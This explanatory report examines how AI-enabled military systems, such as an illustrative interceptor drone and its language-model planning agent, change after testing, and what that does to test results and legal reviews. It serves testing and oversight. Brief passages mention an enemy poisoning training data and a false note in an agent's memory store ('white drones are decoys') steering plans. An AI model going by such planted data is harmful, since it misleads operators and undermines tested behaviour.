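# What counts as a military system learning during operations

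## The parts of a fielded system that can change

Military systems that use artificial intelligence can change after armed forces put them into service. Engineers may install a newly trained version of the software. The software may adjust some of its own settings during a mission, or a neural network may keep training during use. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, may act differently in the afternoon because of reports added to its input that morning. Testers and military lawyers examine a system before it enters service, and whether their conclusions still hold in the field depends on which part of the system has changed since, and how.

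### Training, inference and weights

Developers usually build software that tells a helicopter from an attack drone by fitting a neural network to a large number of labelled pictures, rather than writing the rules by hand. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The first layer takes in the picture's pixels, and the last produces scores, such as 0.90 for "attack drone" and 0.05 for "bird". Changing the weights changes the scores for the same picture.

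Training is the process that sets the weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures the gap between the output and the right answer (the loss, L), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the gap:

w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this update many times. Inference uses the trained network to turn an input into an output and does not change the weights.

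Weights are numerous and hard to interpret individually. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that computer-vision models can have up to hundreds of millions of parameters and some language models billions, and that these numbers generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem. An engineer who compares two sets of weights can see that they differ, but usually has to run both networks to find out what the difference does. Training is also partly random. The department's manual for operational testers, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), notes that the same training data may yield different models over several training runs. Approving a training procedure is therefore weaker than approving the particular weights it produced.

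In offline learning, training finishes before the system goes into use. In online learning, which need not involve an internet connection, training continues during use, on data from operations. The manual's procedure fits offline learning, because testers assess the trained model "when intended learning is complete", using a further set of test data that the developers never see. If a network trains in use, its learning may never be complete. The guidebook's glossary excludes settings such as the learning rate from the deployed model, which is right for a network that has stopped training. A network that trains in the field needs those settings on board, along with the rest of its update rule, the fixed procedure by which a system changes its own weights, parameters or memory. Testers therefore have to examine the update rule as well as the network, because both are part of the fielded system.

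### What determines an output

A compact way to write this down is

y = f(x; w, a, m)

where y is the output, x the present input, w the weights, a the adjustable on-board parameters, and m the stored context and memory. The letter f stands for the rest of the software, including the layout of the network. Whatever stands after the semicolon is what the system carries over from earlier. The present input need not be a single instant: for software that tracks a moving object, x is the last few seconds of video.

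Designers deliberately leave a few parameters in a fielded system adjustable. One might be the score above which the software reports a detection. Suppose a camera model gives a distant speck a score of 0.72. With the threshold at 0.70, the system reports a target. If a rule raises the threshold to 0.75 after a run of false alarms, the system reports nothing, although the picture and the model's weights are the same.

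Stored context, m, matters most for language models, which take in text, called a prompt, and produce more text. An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can take a series of steps towards a goal. Its input contains its instructions, earlier messages and anything else the surrounding software adds. Many agents also save text or data in a memory store and later read it back into their input. The language model receives x and m joined as one long input, so the line between them is a convention, but it is useful because it separates the report that has just arrived from the material left over from before.

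An update rule, U, takes the system from one moment to the next:

(w, a, m) at the next moment = U(w, a, m, x)

If U leaves all three unchanged, the system is only performing inference. Otherwise, something that happened during use will affect what the system does later.

### An interceptor drone as an example

One example is a small interceptor drone that defends a city against attack drones. An onboard model recognises aircraft types from camera images and guides the interceptor to its target. On the ground, a planning agent built on a language model reads radar summaries and crew reports and proposes which interceptors to launch and when.

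Much of this exists. *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) describes the Zirka, a drone whose vision software detects, tracks and steers towards a target, leaving the crew mostly to manage the closing speed. Training data also exists. Firms on the government-backed Brave1 Dataroom platform train models on visual and thermal images of aerial targets, covering different weather, times of day and sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The planning agent is more speculative. Its nearest counterpart is Helsing's Contra, an air-defence system that controls interceptors independently, according to *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* (Safronov, 2026). The language model is an assumption made for the example.

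The interceptor could change in four ways:

- In retraining between missions, engineers collect footage of a new type of attack drone, train new weights for the camera model, test them and install them before the next launch.
- In on-board parameter adaptation, a fixed rule re-estimates a few numbers for wind and drag during the flight, and the steering software corrects for a gust or a damaged fin.
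- In an online weight update, the camera model treats frames from its own pursuit as fresh training examples and alters its weights before the flight is over.
- In in-context adaptation, the planning agent holds interceptors back in the evening because its input contains the morning's reports of decoys, while its weights stay the same.

### Five questions that separate the kinds

Changes to a fielded system differ in what changes, what rule governs the change, who approves it before it takes effect, how long it lasts, and whether every unit changes in the same way. The table lists the usual answers.

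| Kind of change | What changes | By what rule | Who approves it first | How long it lasts | Every unit alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining between missions | w | Training that people run and check | Whoever accepts the new version | Until the next version | Yes, once all units have it |
| On-board parameter adaptation | a | A fixed formula | Nobody; designers approved the formula and its limits | Often one mission | No |
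| Online weight update | w | Training on board | Usually nobody | Until a reset or a further update | No, unless units share updates |
| In-context adaptation | m | The agent's software selects text; fixed weights determine its effect | Usually nobody | Until the context clears; longer with a memory store | No, unless agents share a store |

Retraining and online updating both change the weights but differ in almost every other respect. A description such as "the system updates its model from operational data" fits both. For a tester, the important difference is that only retrained weights are examined before they guide an interceptor. A change in procedure can also turn one category into the other. If the interceptor computes new weights in flight but a crew installs them only after a check on the ground, this is retraining between missions, even though the computation happens during a mission.

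An authority can approve a finished version of a system, a bounded set of future versions, or only the rule that generates them. Medicine has examples of the first two. In December 2024 MedTech Dive, a trade publication, described AI medical devices then on the US market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not adapt or change over time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets a manufacturer submit its planned modifications in advance, with the method for developing and validating them and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. When an interceptor corrects for wind several times a second, an authority can approve only the rule for those corrections beforehand.

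The longer a change lasts, the more decisions an error in it can affect. A bad drag estimate that is discarded at landing can spoil one interception, while a false note in the planning agent's memory store ("white drones are decoys") can influence every plan until somebody finds and deletes it. The last column matters for testing. A hundred interceptors with identical weights are copies of one tested object, but if each has trained on its own flights, they differ, and a trial of one is weak evidence about the rest.

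Test authorities already ask for some of this information. The US Department of Defense requires operational test plans to state when, how and how often models are trained, including any training during test events. The department's 2024 manual focuses on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at a task. The manual therefore covers the interceptor's camera model but not its planning agent.

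### Reacting, learning and a changed environment

Learning, in the broad sense, requires that experience change how a system responds to an input it could have met before. An interceptor that banks left because its target banked left has not learned, because only its input changed. Its software, weights, settings and stored data already determined how it would respond to that input. An engineer can check for learning by replaying a recorded input to both the current system and the accepted version, which is the exact configuration that testers approved. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the engineer has to replay each input repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears. Official texts define learning in their own ways, some of them narrower.

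Surprising behaviour alone is poor evidence of learning. The US Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook that some models are brittle, meaning that a very small difference in the input can produce a very different output, and that testers may be unable to recreate the original conditions closely enough to reproduce the result. A camera model may recognise a drone in one frame and miss it in the next even though its weights have not changed.

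The environment can also change around a system that stays the same. Altman (2026) reports in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* that the Geran-4, a Russian attack drone, uses speed and altitude to evade the low-cost interceptors on which Ukraine depends heavily. Suppose an interceptor stops 95 percent of slow drones and 40 percent of fast ones. If fast drones rise from 10 percent of attacks to 60 percent, its overall success rate falls from 89.5 percent to 62 percent, even though the interceptor itself has not changed. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers recount a simpler trick that participants discussed at a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives.

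"Drift", the common word for declining performance in the field, covers both changes in the environment and changes in the system itself. The US Department of Defense lists changes in the operational environment under "performance drift", along with frequent software updates and further learning by the model. Evidence to a UK Parliament committee likewise listed changes in both the data and the algorithms as causes of altered behaviour after deployment. When only the environment has changed, old test results still hold for the conditions they covered, and testers need new trials for the new conditions. When w, a or m has changed, the old results may no longer hold, and testers need to repeat earlier tests to check that nothing that worked has been lost, which is called regression testing.

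The first kind of change often leads to the second. In the symposium's scenario, the tyres led to a software update. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes a similar pattern in Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone video. Operational conditions changed in ways nobody had anticipated, and models needed retraining. Pressure to let systems learn in the field comes largely from opponents who keep adapting.

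### The frozen-model assumption

The frozen-model assumption is that the fielded system behaves as the tested and reviewed version did, because nothing that determines its behaviour has changed. In the notation above, f, w, a and m are the same in the field as in the accepted version.

The assumption that a fielded system is the same as the tested one doesn't imply that the system is good. The assumption can also be false for a system that never learns. Engineers often compress or convert a network so that it will run on a drone's small computer, and the US Department of Defense tells operational testers to consider how this affects the model. If testers examined the large version and the drone carries the small one, the fielded system already differs from the tested one before the first flight.

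Testers assume that a system stays the same after testing whenever they use results from a limited number of trials to predict its performance in the field, an inference that also depends on statistical conditions. They know this assumption can fail. The US Department of Defense states in its guidebook that systems with machine learning can continue to learn and change during operation, and asks that regression testing then cover worst-case as well as average performance. The National Academies concluded that fielded systems need continued testing if learning continually changes them. Commanders and crews rely on the same assumption but have less opportunity to check it, because they base their expectations of an interceptor on training and earlier flights.

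A legal review is a state's assessment of whether the use of a new or modified weapon would be lawful. Under US Army policy, according to a Lieber Institute publication, if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and the weapon needs a new one. That rule works when a person makes the modification and knows it, but when an interceptor changes its own weights during operations, there is no obvious point at which someone would request a new review.

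## What testing infers from a fixed model

Testers might fly an interceptor 300 times before it enters service, and crews might then fly the same type 30,000 times. The trials are useful only if commanders can learn something about the later flights from the failure rate in the trials. Whether they can depends on the frozen-model assumption and on how testers choose and count the trials.

### From trials to a failure rate in the field

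Testers first define what counts as a failure, such as striking anything other than an attack drone. They describe the conditions that crews will face, including the targets, weather and any jamming, and stage engagements that sample those conditions. Then they count the failures, calculate the highest failure rate plausible given that count, and apply that rate to operations. This last step is valid only if the fielded interceptor is the same system, operating conditions are comparable to those in the trials, and the trials were independent, meaning that the result of one didn't help predict the result of another.

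Suppose an interceptor fails with probability p in each engagement. It succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent engagements all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. At a true failure rate of 5 percent, a clean run of 300 flights would be roughly a one-in-five-million event. At 1 percent it would happen about 4.9 percent of the time. Testers conventionally rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit:

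p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. For n = 300, the exact limit is 0.99 percent and the approximation is 1 percent.

| Failure-free trials | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The 95 percent describes the method. If the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would have had no failures. It does not mean that the interceptor has a 95 percent chance of being this good, because that would also depend on what testers had reason to believe before the trials. The limit still allows many failures over enough flights, since a rate of 1 percent over 30,000 flights means about 300 failures. A single failure in the 300 trials would have raised the limit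 to about 1.6 percent.

Trials are easy to overcount. Suppose testers fly ten times on each of 30 mornings, with the same light, wind and target all morning. If the ten results from a morning always agree, the campaign contains 30 independent trials rather than 300, and the limit is 9.5 percent. Playing the same video 300 times to software with no randomness counts as one trial.

Test results are similarly limited by the conditions tested. If only 30 of the 300 flights were against fast drones, the limit for fast drones is 9.5 percent, regardless of the overall figure, and this higher limit applies once the enemy switches to fast drones. With older equipment, engineers could often fill such gaps by reasoning that, for example, a valve that works at 10 and 20 degrees will very probably work at 15. They can do this much less with neural networks. The US Department of Defense (DoD) concedes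 in its February 2025 guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models can be brittle and partly because their output depends in complicated ways on the training data. A claim about untested inputs therefore depends on how well the tested ones represent them. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the data that testers withhold from developers must include examples both like and unlike the training data, and the collection should grow over time.

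### Carrying the result over to a changed version

If engineers install new weights, then strictly speaking the 300 flights tested a different system, and testers would have to fly them all again. They can sometimes avoid this by measuring the disagreement rate, d, which is the share of cases under operational conditions in which the changed system acts differently from the accepted version.

Take any case in which the new version fails. Perhaps the accepted version would have failed there too. If it would have succeeded, the two versions must have acted differently, because the same action in the same case has the same result. Every failure of the new version is therefore either a failure of the accepted version or a disagreement. The accepted version fails in a share p_old of cases and the two disagree in a share d, so

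p_new ≤ p_old + d

If p_old is 1 percent and d is 0.1 percent, the new version fails at most 1.1 percent of the time. If d is 30 percent, the limit rises to 31 percent, which is too high to be useful. The new version may still be much better than the old one, but testers need new trials to show it.

The bound is pessimistic because d counts every difference, including improvements. If the new version spots a drone that the old one missed, d goes up. Testers who have time to examine the disagreements can get a tighter bound by counting only those in which the new version did worse.

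Often d is much easier to measure than a failure rate, because a tester can give recorded inputs to both versions and compare the outputs without knowing the right answer. By the same formula for clean runs, if the versions agree in all of 3,000 independently sampled cases, d is at most 0.1 percent. Adding two limits lowers the confidence somewhat, since either could be wrong. Two limits at 95 percent give a sum that holds with at least 90 percent confidence. To keep 95 percent confidence in the sum, testers can calculate each limit at 97.5 percent, which raises the total in this example from 1.1 to about 1.35 percent.

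An enemy can invalidate the calculation, because d is an average over the conditions that testers sampled. Suppose the two versions differ only when the target is white, and white drones make up 0.5 percent of the traffic. Then d is at most 0.5 percent. If the enemy notices and paints every drone white, d can rise to 100 percent without further change to the interceptor. A low d is therefore strong evidence that the versions behave alike in ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence that they will do so against an enemy who is searching for exceptions.

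### Why a trial has to be a whole engagement

An interceptor's camera might record 500 frames in a 20-second pursuit, but these frames are far from independent trials. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, and each frame depends on what the interceptor has just done. If it turns left early, it sees the target from another side and may fail to recognise it two seconds later. Counting every frame as a trial would turn 300 flights into 150,000 trials and wrongly lower the limit on the failure rate to 0.002 percent.

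The same feedback makes a disagreement rate per frame misleading. If two versions differ in 0.1 percent of frames, and the differences fall at random, they will differ at least once in about 39 percent of pursuits. If the differences cluster in a few difficult flights, that share will be far lower. Only a count of the pursuits in which the versions differ can distinguish these cases. Even a single difference may matter a great deal, because the two versions then fly different paths and receive different input.

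Each trial therefore has to cover a whole engagement, from launch to impact or return, and d has to be the share of engagements in which the versions act differently at any point. For the planning agent on the ground, a trial has to cover the whole raid. An interceptor launched at the first wave of drones is not available for the second, so a launch decision cannot be judged on its own.

A tester can still feed a recorded flight of the accepted version to the new one and see whether the new version would have departed from it, because both versions receive identical inputs until their outputs first differ. After that, the recording shows a flight that the new version would not have made, and testers need a simulator or a real flight to find out how it would have ended. Steering commands will nearly always differ slightly between versions, so testers have to choose a tolerance and show that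 differences within it do not change the outcome.

### Learning as a fixed rule with a larger state

There is a good objection to treating learning as a special problem. Write s for w, a and m together, everything that a system carries forward. Then a learning system is

y = f(x; s), followed by s at the next moment = U(s, x)

Only the state s changes, while f and U stay fixed. An ordinary autopilot also updates an estimate of its speed and position, and nobody calls it a new system each time the estimate changes. On this view, a network that trains in flight is an autopilot with a few hundred million more numbers in its state. Testers can test f, U and the starting value of s as one package.

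The objection is mathematically correct, and the bound for clean runs applies unchanged to such a package. The difficulty is that a trial must now include the system's history as well as its present input, because the output depends on s, and s depends on everything the system has encountered since it entered service.

A reusable interceptor might train a little on each flight and keep the result for 50 flights before a reset. If its weights were fixed, 300 flights without a failure would support a 1 percent limit on the failure rate of any flight under those conditions. If it learns, supporting the same limit for the fiftieth flight takes 300 separate histories of 50 flights each, or 15,000 flights. Three hundred flights would yield only six such histories, and six results without a failure give a limit of 39 percent. The 300 flights can't be counted as independent, because a bad update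 on the second flight can impair the 48 that follow.

Simulation makes long histories cheaper to test. The simulator must produce images that the network handles as it would handle real ones, and if the network is still training, those images must also change it as real ones would. If every simulated sky is slightly too clean, the network may adapt to clean skies, and testers will then learn little from its fiftieth simulated flight about its fiftieth real one.

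The histories used in testing also have to resemble those in the field, which the enemy can partly control. If each flight involves one of ten kinds of engagement, five flights can produce 100,000 different sequences. Testers can sample these, but an opponent who learns how the interceptor updates itself can choose a sequence that testers would rarely draw. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual already requires survivability tests to include a similar threat, data poisoning, which is the manipulation of data to produce undesirable outcomes. If a network trains in use, an enemy could poison its training data through any drone it films.

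The objection still holds for some systems. If a wind estimate depends only on the last ten seconds of flight, and the software discards it at landing, every ordinary engagement contains the whole relevant history. If the state consists of two parameters, each with fixed upper and lower limits, testers can try the extremes and a grid of values in between. Neither method works for hundreds of millions of weights whose values still depend on old flights. The size of the state matters less than how long past experience affects it and how much the state can change the system's behaviour.

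Testers would also not need histories if engineers could show that no experience would make the system disagree with the accepted version in more than a small share of engagements. The bound p_old + d would then apply to every state the system could reach. Measuring d for one updated network does not establish such a limit, because the next update may change d.

### Civil aviation's preference for fixed models

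Civil aviation regulators have largely avoided these difficulties by fixing the model before they certify it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze at approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE also began with models trained offline.

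The preference comes partly from the failure rates that aviation regulators require. For large airliners, they want a catastrophic failure of a system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, trials alone could support that figure only after three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years. Regulators therefore rely heavily on examining the design and how engineers developed it, and then require each aircraft to match the approved design. If a network trained in flight, the aircraft would gradually depart from the design the regulator examined.

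An airline can usually wait for an improved version to pass certification, but a city under nightly attack may not be able to. An airliner also rarely faces an opponent who studies its software to defeat it. Aviation's rule is a good guide to what trials and design reviews can support, but it does not settle how much uncertainty an armed force should accept when keeping the current version is also dangerous.

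### Changes after testing under Directive 3000.09

US weapons policy assumes that the enemy will adapt. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, governs both weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator and semi-autonomous weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Its testing section applies however the department buys the weapon. Testers must examine how the weapon performs in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" and look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole.

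Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must also confirm that people can reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operations. The directive thus treats frequent change as normal, and even as a safety measure, but people make the changes it describes.

After initial operational testing, any further change to the system must undergo appropriate regression testing to check that critical safety features have not deteriorated. Testers use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. This aim is narrow, since a new camera model could leave the abort function intact but cause the system to hit fewer drones. That would raise p_new for a commander who counts a miss as a failure.

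Testers must identify any new operating states that a software change creates. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a state transition matrix as a matrix that characterises the system's ability to pass from one such state to another. For the interceptor, a simple version might look like this:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To abort |
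|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | No | Yes |

If an update allows the interceptor to resume tracking after an abort, one entry in the bottom row changes from "no" to "yes". Under the directive, this change may require new operational testing of the whole weapon. If the update adds a loitering state, testers must characterise how the weapon behaves in that state. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides when either requirement applies.

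This works well for changes in the logic that engineers write. But a change in the weights can alter which pictures move the interceptor from "search" to "track" without changing any entry in the table. The interceptor might begin to track birds, for example, without any new state appearing. Testers could read "vector" broadly enough to include the weights, but then every update in flight would create a new operating state, and nobody could test each one before the interceptor acted on it. The general duty to test "any further changes" applies whether or not a change creates a new state, but testers still couldn't test each update in time.

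The monitoring rules have a similar gap. The military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the "system design or operational environment" that call for more testing. An interceptor that retrains itself in flight is working as designed, possibly in an unchanged environment, so its new weights do not clearly count as either kind of change. A cautious service could still treat them as a design change. The directive separately requires new senior approval for some substantially modified weapons.

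The directive's text may change soon, or may have changed already. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, described the policy. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for revising the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

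### Learning in the US testing manual and guidebook

Directive 3000.09 sets obligations for weapons, while the Department of Defense's 2024 manual gives operational testers procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems of all kinds. The manual requires testers to describe any emergent behaviour and any unfavourable results that appear while a system learns from its input data and starts to act differently. They must also identify which aspects of performance are changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests, which the disagreement rate helps them do.

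Testers need the required record of any training during test events to know how to count flights made before and after the weights change. Suppose an interceptor completes 200 clean flights, receives new weights, and completes another 100. No single version flew 300 times, so testers cannot pool the flights to claim a limit of 1 percent. The last 100 flights alone support a limit of about 3 percent for the new version. The first 200 support a limit of 1.5 percent for the old version, so if replay shows that the two versions disagree in at most 0.2 percent of engagements, the new version's limit is about 1.7 percent.

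Testers may also examine the learning algorithm as a separate component, but the manual does not require it. This is the closest the manual comes to accepting an update rule. Its main procedures concern a trained model and its integration into a larger system. After fielding, program managers need criteria that trigger further testing, and testers must support ways to detect shifts in the data, disengage the system and return to an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version is especially valuable for a system that learns, because it brings back the weights used in the original trials.

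The department intends to lift the manual's exclusion of reinforcement learning and generative AI once test procedures for them mature. The operational test office had earlier sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), so it was sponsoring research on evolving systems at about the time it wrote the manual. The manual has probably not changed since, though the evidence is weak. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed no revision as of June 2026, but it does not list the manual's original publication either.

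In its 2025 guidebook, the US Department of Defense gives non-binding advice to developmental testers, who work with engineers while a system is still being developed. It warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests, and recommends involving testers from the start of development. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish properties of software, as a complement to physical tests. If engineers can prove that a limit holds for every value of s in a learning system, testers need not sample histories to check that limit. The department leaves generative AI and a fuller account of reinforcement learning to later releases of the guidebook.

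The guidebook concentrates on machine learning and excludes "procedural AI", software that follows human-written rules, on the ground that ordinary software testing is adequate for it. A handwritten rule that corrects for wind would count as procedural AI even though it changes the interceptor's settings many times in one flight. The guidebook's main guidance would apply to a camera model whose weights never change after training. The distinction depends on how developers produced the software, so a tester who wants to know whether old results still apply also has to ask what the software changes in use.

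## Retraining between missions under human supervision

When the National Academies examined military models in 2023, most did not learn by themselves in the field. Developers trained and tested them first, and engineers who later retrained them under operational conditions had to run regression tests. Each version of the interceptor's camera model therefore stays fixed from installation until people replace it. The frozen-model assumption can hold for each version, but it fails if a commander treats a year's versions as one tested system.

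### From recorded flights to a new version

The cycle starts with recordings. Suppose the enemy introduces a jet-powered drone and the interceptors keep missing it. Crews collect the interceptors' video, ground radar tracks and reports of what each target turned out to be. These recordings are a skewed sample. If interceptors launch only when the existing software reports a target, crews get no close-up video of the drones the software overlooks, which are the cases engineers need most.

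Engineers then choose which recordings to use, and people label them. The enemy has some influence over this data, since it decides what the cameras record. The National Academies warn that a model's performance could fall significantly if it learns from corrupted or poisoned data, especially if nobody notices. Retraining on the ground at least gives people a chance to inspect the data first. Testers have to withhold whole flights from developers, since a model trained on one frame has in effect been trained on the next.

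The training program can start from random weights or continue from the current ones. Continuing is quicker, but a network trained only on footage of the new drone may get worse at recognising older ones, so engineers usually mix in older footage.

Testers run the retrained model on old and new test cases, check it on the drone's small onboard computer and test it in flight. An official then approves or rejects that exact set of weights. Whether the new version also needs a new legal review is a separate question. Crews can confirm they are installing the approved file by checking that its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, matches the approved one.

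After installation, crews watch for signs of trouble, although they often can't tell whether the software was right. Wreckage may confirm a hit, but a drone that the software ignored may leave no trace in the interceptor's records. If the new version performs badly, crews can reinstall the previous weights, provided these still run with the rest of the software, but the previous version still misses the jet drone.

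A service that installs a new version every week fields 52 models a year under one name. During each changeover, some interceptors carry the old version and some the new. Small losses can also add up if testers compare each version only with the one before. If every update causes new failures in 0.1 percent of cases, after 52 updates the fleet could fail in up to 5.2 percent of cases that the first version handled correctly, even though no single comparison would have shown more than 0.1 percent. Testers can catch this by also comparing every new version with the original accepted one.

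### New errors behind a better average

Suppose a camera model identifies 92 percent of targets correctly and its replacement identifies 94 percent. The replacement is better on average, but it may still get some cases wrong that the old model got right. Researchers call each of these a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is their share of all cases. A positive flip is a case that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right.

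| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 90% | 2% |
| **Old version wrong** | 4% | 4% |

The old version fails in 8 percent of cases. The update introduces errors in 2 percent of cases (negative flips) and corrects them in 4 percent (positive flips), so the new version fails in 6 percent. In 10,000 cases, the update corrects 400 errors and introduces 200, so a third of the new version's 600 errors are ones that crews have not seen before.

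The 200 new errors may do much more harm than the 400 repairs do good. Few commanders would accept an update that made the interceptor catch drones it used to miss but also attack friendly helicopters. The errors may also be concentrated in one type of target. If all 200 involve a type that makes up 4 percent of traffic and that the old version always recognised, accuracy for that type falls from 100 to 50 percent while the overall score improves.

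Unlike the disagreement rate, the negative flip rate requires testers to know the right answers, but only for cases where the two versions disagree. A negative flip can't occur where both give the same answer. If testers run both versions on 10,000 recorded images and the versions disagree on about 600, testers need to label only those 600.

### How often updates introduce errors

Even two networks of the same design can fail on different pictures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3 percent of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent. If the first network was right and the second wrong in half of those disagreements, replacing the first with the second would cause negative flips on 5.2 percent of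 images, with no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a design from 2012, with a far more accurate network still caused negative flips on about 3 percent.

Yan and colleagues also reduced negative flips by penalising the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on examples that the old model had got right. Between two networks of the same design, negative flips fell from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the new model's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 percent.

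Retraining is harder when the model needs an additional category, as an interceptor's does when it meets a new type of drone. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an old model on half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and a larger new one on all of them. Errors on the original categories fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent, but 6.14 percent of images were negative flips, which the old model had classified correctly and the new one got wrong. When the new model was no larger than the old one, errors on those categories rose to 28.40 percent and negative flips to 9.15 percent.

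In their account, this happens because new categories leave less room between the old ones and can interfere with those they resemble. In a smaller experiment, adding dogs made cats harder to recognise. Adding a jet drone could likewise make an interceptor worse at recognising small jet aircraft that it must not attack. A training method that protects the gaps around old categories reduced the 6.14 percent to 3.49 percent, which still leaves many new errors.

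Language models can lose more correct answers in an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of small open models. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 on a broad multiple-choice exam, but got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. That is 29.3 percent of the old model's correct answers, the measure Sheng and Lu use, or 12.2 percent of all 3,000 questions, the measure Yan and colleagues use. On school mathematics, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers. Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, so the rates may differ for larger models that reason before they answer.

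Software that flagged likely flips would help, but *ELODI* (2022) reports that negative flips include high-confidence mistakes, so checking for low confidence would miss some of them. Sheng and Lu tested how well the new model's confidence separated flips from other cases on the exam. When they already knew that the old model had been right, the confidence score ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82 to 85 percent of the time. Without that knowledge, which crews in the field would usually lack, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, not far above guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of inputs back to the old model. Only one of three trials produced a clear net gain, and in that trial the method repaired 5 of 17 flips.

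An update can also make a model easier to deceive, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats separately from lost accuracy. The new camera model might do well on ordinary footage but be fooled by a decoy that the old one recognised. Regression tests therefore need to include old decoys and camouflage.

Replacing other components can have similar effects. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures losses on individual queries after engineers replace a retriever, the search software that finds documents for a language model. The interceptor's planning agent could make new mistakes after such a replacement even if its weights did not change.

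### Software changes on the X-62A

One research team testing software on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly, could update the software using flight data and fly the new version within hours. The aircraft made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. That team's software fought a simulated opponent at long range, while another team's practised dogfighting against simulated AI opponents. Engineers switched between algorithms in minutes.

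In 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the official count of more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The count is evidence of rapid engineering, but it doesn't measure retraining, because new weights are not lines of code. It also doesn't show how much the aircraft's behaviour changed.

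The team could move this quickly because the aircraft had safeguards that did not depend on the AI. Safety pilots on board could disengage it, and AFRL credits a separate safety trip system with making rapid reflights possible. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Other flights may have gone less smoothly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recalls that test pilots shut off the autonomy because of behaviours that had looked exciting in simulation.

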